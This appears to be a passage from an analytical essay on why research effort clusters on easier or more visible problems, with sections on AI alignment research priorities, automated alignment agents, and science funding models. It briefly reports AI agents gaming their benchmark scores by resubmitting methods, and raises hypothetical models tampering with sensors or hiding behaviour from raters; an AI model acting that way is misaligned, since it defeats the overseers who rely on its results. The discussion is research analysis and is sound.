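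Hendrix estimated that, after allowing for levels of conflict, former British colonies in Africa received about 73% more attention in that journal than other countries. If the former colonies deserved no more attention than the others, and the two groups were otherwise equal, this imbalance would waste only about 4% of research effort under the logarithmic benchmark. If better records made research in the former colonies 73% more productive, the imbalance would waste nothing. The loss could exceed 4% if attention is also badly divided within each group, as the comparison of Kenya with Ethiopia suggests, since Ethiopia is more violent and more exposed to climate change but researchers have written less about it.

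Reinforcement could have produced a gap of that size from a smaller initial preference. In the two-field model with a reinforcement strength of 0.5, an initial preference of about 32% would eventually grow to 73%. Hendrix lists existing literature and professional networks among the factors that attract researchers to a country. But his estimate covers the whole period at once, so it can't show whether a modest preference grew over time or a strong one was there from the start.

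## Is AI safety research concentrated on the easier problems?

AI safety researchers have no agreed measure of which problems are most dangerous, whereas climate researchers can compare a country's share of studies with its exposure to climate change. Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. John Wentworth, who favours mathematical approaches to alignment, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists are searching under the streetlight, working on easy problems rather than those that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives.

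Wentworth doesn't try to prove this. He says it would take hundreds of pages to answer every researcher's defence of their own work, so he refers sceptics to earlier essays and concentrates on how the field got this way.

The count of machine-learning conference papers gives some support to the claim that the field is lopsided. Only 1.2% of the safety papers were about the mathematics of ideal reasoning, an area close to the work Wentworth admires. Theorists' share of the field is probably larger than that, because they often publish elsewhere.

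But a small share isn't necessarily too small. Under the logarithmic benchmark, if this kind of theory should get 2% of the field's effort, giving it 1.2% wastes only about 0.3% of the total. The waste rises to 12% if it should get 10%, and to 79% if it should get half. Wentworth and his critics could therefore agree on how many papers there are of each kind and still disagree about whether the field divides its effort badly.

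### Who stays and who leaves

Wentworth thinks selection is the largest part of the explanation. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each perhaps on a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

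Researchers can end up concentrated on easier problems even if none of them prefer those problems. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between an easier problem and a harder one, and that the two deserve equal effort. At each grant renewal, 80% of those on the easier problem continue, but only 40% of those on the harder one do. After two renewals, 32 people are left on the easier problem and 8 on the harder one, a split that wastes 20% of their effort. These invented figures show that selection can work very quickly if hard problems yield almost nothing in the first few months. The misallocation would then come from a strong bias at each decision rather than a slight one that grew.

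Funders reward visible progress partly because they can't easily measure whether a project makes catastrophe less likely. One sympathetic reader pointed out that this is hard to fix, because when good work produces no visible results for years, funders can't easily tell the people doing it from people who are making no progress.

Wentworth acknowledges that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. Alice's departure is a loss only if somebody could have made progress on her problem. If nobody could, her problem is like Hamming's example of antigravity, which nobody had a way to attack. Wentworth believes some people can make progress on the hard problems, especially physicists, and says that many participants at ILIAD, a theory conference, saw ways to attack them. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through effective altruist student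 clubs, which bring in typical science and engineering undergraduates who, in his view, lack the technical knowledge to find a starting point.

Later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* disagreed about this diagnosis. One found it insightful. Another said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, and that much of what he called streetlighting was sensible attention to tractability. The same critic had earlier argued that the real problem was bad incentives, which smarter recruits would also face.

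Wentworth also describes selection by AI companies. A hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI consults two experts on its risks. One thinks safety is incompatible with racing, while the other's views can be stretched to permit it, so the executive adopts a version of those views as company policy. This is a bias towards convenient beliefs rather than easy problems, because the company might still fund very difficult research that didn't require it to slow down. The critical reviewer agreed that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

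### Flinching from the hard part

Selection acts on people who have already tried a problem, but Wentworth thinks many newcomers never get that far. His third character, Carol, is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge. She realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and so hide the failures they need to learn from. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns within seconds to something easier.

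Carol finds a reason for her choice of problem only afterwards. She may add an assumption that makes the problem simpler and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that partial progress is useful, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider whether her choice is justified, because the people around her treat her work as valuable.

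This explanation is hard to test because the reasons Wentworth regards as excuses can also be correct. Muehlhauser defended starting with easy questions because they supply clues to harder ones, and Carol would say the same. Wentworth adds that if someone argues Carol out of one excuse, she will promptly find another, but a researcher with several good reasons would also have another one ready. If she never returned to the original problem, even after the easier work had given her something to try, that would be a better sign of flinching.

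The evidence is mostly anecdotal. Wentworth mentions a workshop where participants had to solve levels of a puzzle game on the first attempt and apparently also assumed away part of the difficulty. One reader doubted that people flinch from difficulties as he describes, since alignment researchers gain respect by pointing out new ones. Another said his account matched about half of their experience. Even a critic who thought theorists dismissed practical work too casually agreed that newcomers give tractability too much weight because quick feedback is comforting.

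Another possible explanation for the shortage of theorists is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which pioneered the mathematical approach to alignment, later more or less declared defeat. A theorist it had once supported thought many people took this to mean that the whole approach was doomed. If so, one organisation's failure put researchers off a line of work that others might have continued successfully, which would be path dependence rather than a preference for easy problems.

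### Could the easy work still lead somewhere?

One critic compared alignment with the early history of language models. Many older language researchers said that neural networks were learning only the surface of language, and that making them larger was no progress towards real intelligence. The critic thought they had a point about the networks' shallowness, since even fairly recent ones had trouble with basic reasoning. But they were wrong to conclude that the networks were a dead end. Work on a hard problem may not look relevant to it until much later.

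In the discussion, Wentworth accepted that progress can be indirect and that most work in any field is poor. He objected that the most popular alignment work is poor too, and will stop being relevant once AI systems change. The critic replied that popularity had been just as misleading in AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and a paper on how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out, though it now looks like one of the most important in the field. This history supports both sides, because it shows that apparently shallow work can succeed and that a field can spend years favouring the wrong topics.

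The two of them agreed that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might be on the right track. Wentworth said it would plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as much time. But another participant in the discussion thought too many junior researchers were already working on it. So people can agree that the field crowds onto some topics but disagree about which ones.

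Wentworth's critics and sympathisers also draw opposite conclusions from the shortage of time. One critic argued that if advanced AI is only about five years away, the best work fits existing methods, because companies won't adopt an entirely new approach in time. One sympathiser thought that today's field would eventually solve alignment through many easy steps, but that the deadline is too close for those steps to add up to a solution.

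Theoretical work can also go wrong, because a mathematician may get no warning when her assumptions stop describing real systems and could spend years on results that are correct but useless. Defenders of Wentworth's own theory, which concerns the concepts different minds are likely to share, answered that experiments on existing AI models had begun to support it. A sceptic replied that advanced systems would need to rely very heavily on those shared concepts before anyone could use the theory to control them.

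Several critics also rejected the assumption that Bob's work on debate is worthless. One said that the usual objections to debate and to proposals for eliciting latent knowledge concern worst cases. Such objections would justify giving up on a whole class of solutions if they proved that none could work, but they don't prove that. Theorists also disagree about what the hard parts are. Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, published a list of 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded much of the field.

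This disagreement makes it unreasonable to be sure that Wentworth is right, but it doesn't justify ignoring him. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory Wentworth favours deserves half of all effort, and that otherwise it deserves 2%. Under the logarithmic benchmark, the planner should give the theory the probability-weighted average of these shares, which is about 12%, or ten times its share of the conference papers. A planner who gave Wentworth's view only a 1% chance would give the theory about 2.5%.

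### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai (2025) went further in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, arguing that solving some safety problems may do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it and tell whether anyone has solved it. They are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed while such a problem is unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or lies in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy a system without noticing it.

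If researchers solve a legible problem sooner, companies will deploy advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to find and solve the illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) gives examples of AI safety problems. Human morality may be partly a product of competition for status, so faithfully carrying out people's moral views could have frightening results. AI could also corrupt people's values by giving them so much power, or manipulate them without anyone intending it. It would be hard to write a test showing a company's board that these problems had been solved.

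A problem's legibility doesn't always match how easy it is to solve. Dai suggests that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss a problem that leaders can't see, which connects the argument to neglect. The argument also allows for the possibility that another researcher does harm, whereas under the logarithmic benchmark another researcher always adds something.

An invented example shows how much depends on what leaders would do. In this example, deployment is safe only if researchers have solved both a legible and an illegible problem. They will solve the legible one in year 10, or in year 8 with extra work. The chance that they have solved the illegible one rises by 5 percentage points a year.

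| What leaders do | Chance of safe deployment without the extra work | Chance with the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a solution to the legible problem | 50% | 40% |
| Deploy in year 8 regardless | 0% | 40% |

The extra work does harm if leaders are certain to wait, but it does good on balance if there is more than a one-in-five chance that they would deploy in year 8 anyway. The threshold changes with the numbers, but the argument holds only if leaders are fairly likely to wait.

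Readers of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that decision-makers would refuse to deploy AI systems with obvious safety problems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This is weak evidence, because an official may tolerate an offensive chatbot and still refuse a system that experts think could kill millions. Another reader argued more generally that people under competitive pressure can be remarkably bad at noticing obvious problems.

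One reader thought that legible work does more direct harm by making the illegible problems worse. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes chatbots more helpful, but it could also teach a model to hide whatever its raters would dislike.

Dai anticipated the objection that hard problems may depend on easier ones, and attributed it to Christiano. If researchers must learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones, work on legible problems is a necessary first step. Dai questioned how promising the existing approaches are for aligning those more capable models, and asked whether working on even less legible problems might be safer and more valuable.

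Legible problems may also be legible because they matter. One reader worried that, if so, Dai's argument might draw scarce researchers away from urgent problems into fruitless speculation, and suspected that many neglected problems deserve neglect. The same reader suggested that most of Dai's philosophical questions could wait until people had built advanced AI, provided the AI accepted correction. Dai has long worried about who would correct it. If the public or a few powerful people could change the system's values whenever they liked, the original question about human morality would come up again.

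Legibility also comes in degrees, and work on solving an obscure problem can increase it. A partial solution may give leaders their first clear picture of the problem.

### What automated researchers work on

AI systems have begun to do some alignment research themselves, and so far they have done best on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to fix ten faults in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (disguised requests for harmful help). They chose these faults because they are widely studied and plausible in deployed models, and noted that many such faults already have public benchmarks. They contrasted these faults with eliciting latent knowledge, the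 problem Alice could not solve, where it is hard to tell whether an answer is right.

For each fault, four AI agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, used it to train a small model for about half an hour and received a score. They shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard. Another copy of Claude checked their code and rejected any method that copied a stronger model or used the test data.

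Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. They combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and 10% on a fourth would score 48%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that made no improvement on one benchmark would score zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

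In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every fault they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

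Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150.

The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas and the human researchers could not. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals, while the agents' figure takes the best of many attempts in each run, more than 150 in one case. Anthropic also says the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human idea, which implies that the human idea closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.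 Both Anthropic and Chen and colleagues say the comparison between agents and humans isn't direct.

The agents concentrated on familiar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on an influential earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used a single family of training methods. Some copying was probably useful. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum, the score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and when they removed the literature survey instead, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each test was a single run, so the evidence is only suggestive.

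Two more agents had to propose methods that an AI judge considered new. In the simulated conversations, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The judge rated the human ideas for these two faults as slightly less novel than the agents' ordinary winning methods, so human researchers also stay close to the literature.

People had chosen the problems, so these figures can only show agents converging on methods. Automation could still change which problems get solved. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents need a benchmark to improve against. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each test slow. The researchers worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

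A score can also mislead. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often an agent resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier result. None of these attempts became a reported method. Such errors would be harder to catch on problems without a reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on these problems could look convincing while containing serious mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident that a dangerous system is safe.

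Researchers can sometimes turn part of a hard problem into a measurable one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers on this task. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated experiments to test ways of evaluating the less measurable work.

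The effect of AI agents on the field will depend on how people respond. Suppose a measurable problem and an unmeasurable one deserve equal effort, and 50 researchers work on each. Agents then add the equivalent of 100 more researchers to the measurable problem. If nobody moves, the split becomes 75/25 and wastes 13% of the effort. If everyone on the measurable problem moves to the unmeasurable one, the split is even again. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find. Refining those methods would keep people on the measurable problem, while building a benchmark for a neglected problem could let agents work on it too.

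## What pulls research back towards neglected problems?

Researchers in a crowded field have a selfish reason to leave it. If a hundred people are pursuing the same discovery, each has only a small chance of making it first, and someone who tries a neglected approach may do better even if that approach is less promising. Competition for credit can therefore spread researchers out without anyone planning it, but only across problems that other scientists already consider important. Drawing people to other problems usually takes deliberate effort. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, judges that there is more evidence about the problems of American science than about effective solutions.

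### Competing to be first

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist chooses the better method, all of them use X-rays, and they will never find a structure that only model building can reveal. The group would do better to split between the two methods. Kitcher argued that chemists who cared only about winning a prize might do this without intending to.

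Suppose there are 100 chemists. With plenty of people, X-rays have a 60% chance of success and model building has 30%, and at most one of the methods can work. In one of Kitcher's formulas, a method's chance of success with n people is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its best possible chance and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. If k is 0.2, the first few people make a big difference and later ones make very little. When all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to model building has a 5.4% chance, because she shares the method with nobody. Others follow until 67 are using X-rays and 33 are building models, when nobody gains by moving. The group's chance of finding the structure has risen from 60% to 90%. A planner would have divided the chemists about equally, but that would improve the group's chance by less than a tenth of a percentage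 point.

This works because one person can make useful progress alone. Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. Suppose each method reaches its full potential only with 30 people, and the first few achieve little. A lone model builder then has about a 0.1% chance of winning the prize, so she and everyone else stay with the crowd. But if eight chemists moved together, each would have a nearly 0.7% chance, and others would gain by joining them. Kitcher suggested that laboratory heads who take their students with them can start such a move. A funder could do the same by paying for a whole group at once.

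Michael Strevens connected the argument to science's old priority rule, which rewards only the first person to make a discovery, however close others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he explained the rule as a way of dividing effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. In practice, Hill and Stein found that second place still earns most of the citations, so scientists have less reason to avoid a crowded project than in Kitcher's example.

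Strevens's later article *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several reasons why one programme might attract far more researchers than it should. He notes that if scientists are biased towards a certain kind of programme, crowding may slow the flow of people into it but can't undo the bias. In the two-field model too, crowding reduces the imbalance caused by a 10% preference but doesn't remove it.

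Kitcher's model also assumes that chemists know how promising each method is and how many people are using it. He defended this as an ordinary idealisation, since scientists often have a rough sense that too many people are working on something. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon were less satisfied, and Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes Kitcher's and Strevens's models behave quite differently. The models are therefore good evidence that competition can divide researchers sensibly, but much weaker evidence that this happens in practice.

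### Who joins the race?

Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, asked which scientists would interrupt their normal work to compete for a major discovery. In their basic model, a scientist joins if

(V − xd) × h/H ≥ F

V is the credit for solving the problem, d is its difficulty, and x is the value of the ordinary work that competitors give up. h is the researcher's own skill and resources, H is the total for everyone competing, and F is what it takes her to get started.

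In an example from Bergstrom and colleagues, three linguists are deciding whether to try to decode some ancient symbols. Credit for decoding them is worth 20, the ordinary work each linguist would give up is worth 5, and starting uses up 4. Alice has 10 units of skill and resources, Bob has 5, and Carol has 4. If Alice and Bob compete, Alice expects to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that the best-equipped scientists will work on big problems while the others continue with their usual work. But the model doesn't ensure that the right number join, because each scientist considers her own chance of winning rather than how much sooner society will have the answer.

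Publishing work in small steps can also keep people away from the hard part of a problem. In another of their examples, two microbiologists study how a songbird disease spread to poultry. Sequencing the bacterium takes little investment and earns a lot of credit, while working out how its mutations act takes more investment and earns half as much. If the scientists can publish the sequence separately, the less well-equipped one helps with the sequencing and then leaves. If only a complete solution counts, both continue to the end, and the benefit to society is about 8% higher. Bergstrom and colleagues chose these numbers to show that sharing partial results can do harm, and sharing may still speed up research in most cases. Still, the example shows how a race for credit can produce a streetlight effect by attracting more people to a problem's easy stages than to its hard ones.

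### When peers don't see the problem

All of this depends on how much other scientists value a solution. If the linguists' peers valued it at 8 instead of 20, even Alice would lose by trying, despite having no competitors. An empty field attracts nobody if success in it earns little credit, however much society would benefit. Bergstrom and colleagues note that academia may undervalue problems that matter a great deal to society. Competition is therefore more likely to spread people among rival solutions to a famous problem than to draw them to an obscure one.

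Recognition may also come too late to influence a researcher's choice. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Ronald Vale and Anthony Hyman distinguish between announcing a result and having other scientists accept that it is correct and interesting. Jobs and grants follow acceptance, which often takes longest for the most novel discoveries. A researcher on a two-year contract may need a new job before their result is accepted.

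Rewarding researchers for citations could worsen the neglect. Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, modelled researchers who try to maximise their citations and found that they put too much effort into popular topics. The problem is likely to be greater in disciplines where people are equally good at many topics, perhaps because they have less reason to stay with an unpopular one. This result is theoretical, and the evidence from genetics suggests the opposite, since papers on less popular genes have tended to be cited more. Citations may therefore be a smaller obstacle to work on neglected problems than the difficulty of getting a project funded and finished.

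### Disagreeing for long enough

Researchers can abandon a good approach too soon, even when everyone recognises the problem. In 1875 two bacteriologists proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, while other scientists blamed excess acid. Both ideas had supporters until 1954, when Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory, although Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, couldn't publish his results, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in a human stomach in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that it causes most ulcers.

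This could happen even if every researcher acted reasonably. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, so it made sense to trust it. The harm came from nearly everyone trusting it at once, which left few people to discover the mistake.

In a philosopher's computer simulation, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods she thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to. When all the scientists see each other's results, a run of unlucky results can lead the whole group to give up the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would change their minds. Groups in which each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours settled on the better method more often. Making scientists stubborn also helped, but only when they shared all their results. Stubborn scientists with few links often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

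The simulation exaggerates the danger in one respect. The better method succeeded 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, so choosing the wrong one did almost no harm. A group would be less likely to make that mistake if the difference were large. Philosophers have also found that results from such models often change with their assumptions, although the value of temporary disagreement appears to be one of the more robust findings.

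*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different ways to improve group decisions work by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer. This can happen when people are slow to change their habits, misunderstand one another, or have few contacts. Few science funders would deliberately make communication worse, but they could support several independent centres without requiring them all to adopt the same approach.

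### Paying scientists to change topic

Competition within a problem may also fail to move people between fields because, as Kitcher acknowledged, retraining is difficult. The economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to overcome that difficulty. He examined which scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited applications on a particular topic, and how far the topic was from their earlier work. According to the American Council on Science and Health, he used grant data from 2002 to 2009 and measured the distance by comparing the wording of each invitation with the scientists' published abstracts.

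An early draft of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) reported that persuading a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year (summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). These figures imply that the usual funding was about $330,000 a year. Myers described a one-standard-deviation change as qualitatively small. The published version gives no dollar figure in its summary but also concludes that even a small change of topic takes a substantial amount of money.

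An extra $1 million also pays for research, so it is not entirely lost. Myers found that the additional expense might be more than offset because targeted grants attract more productive scientists. His earlier dissertation, *Three Essays On The Costs Of Inducing Innovation* (Myers, 2017), also found that the NIH can direct work into particular areas and that this work is significantly more productive than average. Some of that gain may not be a gain for science as a whole. If a productive scientist would have done equally good work on her old topic, her move takes as much from that topic as it adds to the new one. Moving her still helps if the new topic is more neglected.

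The wording of a grant is also an imperfect measure of what scientists do. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared large European Union and NIH programmes using descriptions of funded projects and the publications that followed. The programmes clearly changed which projects received money but had a more moderate effect on the resulting research. The study attributes this to structural constraints on how scientists produce health knowledge. Applicants may also use the funder's preferred terms to describe work they already wanted to do. A funder that counts grants on a neglected topic will therefore probably overestimate how much new research those grants produce.

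It may be cheaper to attract people before they specialise. A doctoral student has fewer skills to abandon than a professor with a laboratory, although even applicants to doctoral programmes face some penalty for changing discipline. Myers's figures cover established scientists making small moves, so they don't show how much it would cost to build a new field from students.

### Do new tools widen the search?

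Funders can also make neglected problems easier to study. In 2014 the NIH began Illuminating the Druggable Genome, a programme on little-studied proteins from families that drugs often act on, such as ion channels and kinases. It gathered existing information about proteins in a public database and paid for new tools to study some of them. The programme addresses the circular argument that Edwards described by supplying tools before anyone has shown that a protein matters.

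The nuclear receptors give some reason to expect this to work, since papers on a receptor increased after a good chemical probe became available. Phan and colleagues found that inequality in research across proteins had barely fallen by 2022, but the overall distribution can't show whether the programme worked. It concentrated on a few hundred of roughly 20,000 human proteins, and these had so few papers that doubling the research on them would hardly have changed the total. A better test would compare these proteins with equally obscure ones outside the programme, and count papers from laboratories that the programme did not fund, since those laboratories should have joined in if the tools started a lasting line of research.

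AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2021 its developers released predictions for almost every human protein, which removed one obstacle to studying neglected ones. Previously, scientists could spend years finding a shape by experiment, and they had more reason to do so for a protein they already cared about. The predictions should therefore have reduced the advantage of familiar proteins. But a scientist who knows an obscure protein's shape may still have no antibody to detect it, no probe to switch it off and no reason to think it matters in disease. Before AlphaFold, useful information in databases had not been enough to attract scientists to most neglected genes.

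Phan and colleagues' figures end too soon after AlphaFold's release to show its effect on the distribution of research. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing proteins that had a good experimental structure before 2021, and so gained little from the predictions, with similar proteins that had none. If AlphaFold led researchers to study a wider range of proteins, the number of papers should have grown faster for the second group after the release. The count would need to exclude papers that only report a predicted shape, because these could increase without anyone learning what the protein does.

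AI tools seem to have narrowed what scientists study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that scientists who use AI advance faster in their careers, but that research using AI collectively covers a narrower range, moves towards areas with the most data and leads to less follow-on engagement. They interpret this as a sign that AI tools automate established fields instead of opening new ones.

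This pattern closely resembles the streetlight effect, but it may have another explanation. Scientists in data-rich fields have more use for AI, so they may adopt it more often even if it doesn't change what anyone studies. A narrower focus would also be sensible if AI opened up valuable questions that nobody could tackle before.

A tool that only makes existing work faster gives people less reason to change fields. Suppose two equally valuable fields have 50 researchers each, and AI doubles what everyone in one of them can do. Under the logarithmic benchmark, the ideal division is still 50/50, because each researcher in the faster field does twice as much, but the field has also used up more of its best opportunities, and the two effects cancel. Researchers who see only that they could publish twice as many papers in the faster field would still move there, and it would become too crowded.

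AlphaFold is consistent with the wider pattern. A tool can help neglected topics if someone has applied it to all of them and published the results, as AlphaFold's developers did for human proteins, but a tool that each laboratory must train on its own data will mostly help topics that already have data. Even AlphaFold depends on past research, and its predictions are generally less reliable for proteins with few known relatives.

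### Lotteries and safer gambles

A grant lottery selects projects at random instead of by predicting which will succeed. The philosopher Shaw (2021) proposed one because he doubts that anyone can foresee the content of future research well enough to plan it. New Zealand's Health Research Council and some other funders have used lotteries to choose among applications that pass an initial check.

A lottery can remove the effect of reviewers' preference for familiar work, but it can't fund proposals that nobody submits. Suppose 10 of 100 acceptable applications are about a neglected problem, and there is money for 20. If reviewers were half as likely to choose those applications as the others, they would fund about one of them, while a lottery would fund two on average. That would be a small improvement if the problem deserved half the grants.

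Reviewers are also only one of many obstacles. In the earlier example of ten biased decisions, making one of them by lottery only reduces wasted effort from 10% of the total to 8.5%. The reduction could be larger if the lottery led scientists to write unusual proposals that they had expected reviewers to reject. But if a panel first decides which applications are good enough to enter the draw, its bias can return.

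Foster and colleagues recommended two other ways to encourage risk: funding scientists instead of individual projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, and funding risky projects more aggressively. A scientist with several years of secure funding can spread her risk a little, as a funder does, because success on one project can make up for failure on another. Simulations suggest that schemes that reward risky research have a small but significant effect on a scientific community's progress. But risky projects don't necessarily address neglected problems, and a scientist who is free to take risks may choose a daring project in a crowded field.

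### Choosing problems deliberately

Prioritisation research is the study of which problems deserve more effort, done before anyone chooses a project. Effective altruists call for more of it, and one way to do it is their framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Unlike a lottery, it can direct people to a problem on which nobody has submitted a proposal. It also requires people to write down their estimates so that others can check them, as GiveWell did when it found the errors in the deworming figures.

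People who rank problems to correct a shared bias can become locked in too, and so create a new one. Once an organisation has put a problem at the top of its list, it hires specialists, trains newcomers and persuades donors to support work on it. Each of them would lose something if the ranking changed. Newcomers may also trust the list because so many capable people follow it, even if most of them have never checked it.

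GiveWell's history is partial evidence against this objection. GiveWell started in global health, and Karnofsky and others there later built Open Philanthropy, which supported causes that are harder to measure, including AI safety. This is the second step that Muehlhauser recommended. But they took it by creating a separate organisation, and GiveWell still concentrates on global health. It may be easier to found a new organisation than to change one whose staff and donors joined for its original purpose.

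Concentrated funding is a more serious worry. AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences credit Open Philanthropy far more often than any other philanthropic funder. If one funder's judgement dominates a field, its mistakes will affect the whole field. Suppose two problems deserve equal effort, but each funder mistakenly splits its money 75/25 and is equally likely to favour either problem. With a single funder, the field wastes 13% of its effort. With ten equally large funders who make their mistakes independently, the average waste is only 1.3%, because most of the errors cancel. If all ten relied on the same ranking, their errors would not cancel, and the field would again waste 13%.

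Prioritisation research therefore works best when several groups do it separately and publish their reasoning. This is hard to arrange, because they tend to read the same reports and hire from the same small pool of people.

### Which part of the process should a remedy target?

A remedy can reduce researchers' initial bias, make the bias less widely shared, or weaken the reinforcement that amplifies it. The two-field model gives a rough idea of when each would help most. The table below compares two cases. In the first, newcomers have a 10% preference for the easier field and reinforcement strength is 0.9. In the second, they are twice as likely to choose the easier field, but reinforcement strength is 0.5.

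| Change | Effort wasted: slight bias, strong reinforcement | Effort wasted: large bias, weaker reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% |
| Halve the extra preference for the easier field | 3% | 8% |
| Give a quarter of newcomers the opposite preference | 3% | 5% |
| Lower the strength of reinforcement by 0.1 | 3% | 15% |

With a slight bias and strong reinforcement, the three changes are about equally effective. With a large bias and weaker reinforcement, changing people's preferences or recruiting people with different ones works much better. Human genetics is probably closer to the second case, because some genes were much easier to study than others from the start. That favours making tools for neglected proteins over trying to make popular ones less attractive.

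Targeted grants and new tools mainly reduce the initial bias, by making the neglected field more rewarding or easier to work in. Independent funders and loosely connected research groups make a bias less widely shared. Recruiting people with unusual training, as Wentworth wants alignment researchers to do, would have the same effect. Stronger rewards for being first weaken reinforcement, because they make a crowded field less attractive. In the laboratory game, players explored more when fewer of them could profit from the same discovery.

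The strength of reinforcement also determines whether a temporary programme can have a permanent effect. When it is below 1, the fields eventually return to the same ratio however many people a funder moves, so the funder must keep paying or make a lasting change, such as creating a tool that scientists keep using. The return can be very slow, so a ten-year programme may still do good for decades. When reinforcement is well above 1, one large temporary programme can be enough. At a strength of 2, a funder that makes the less appealing of two established fields slightly more than 10% larger than its rival can stop paying, because newcomers will then favour that field on their own, even if the funder chose the wrong one.
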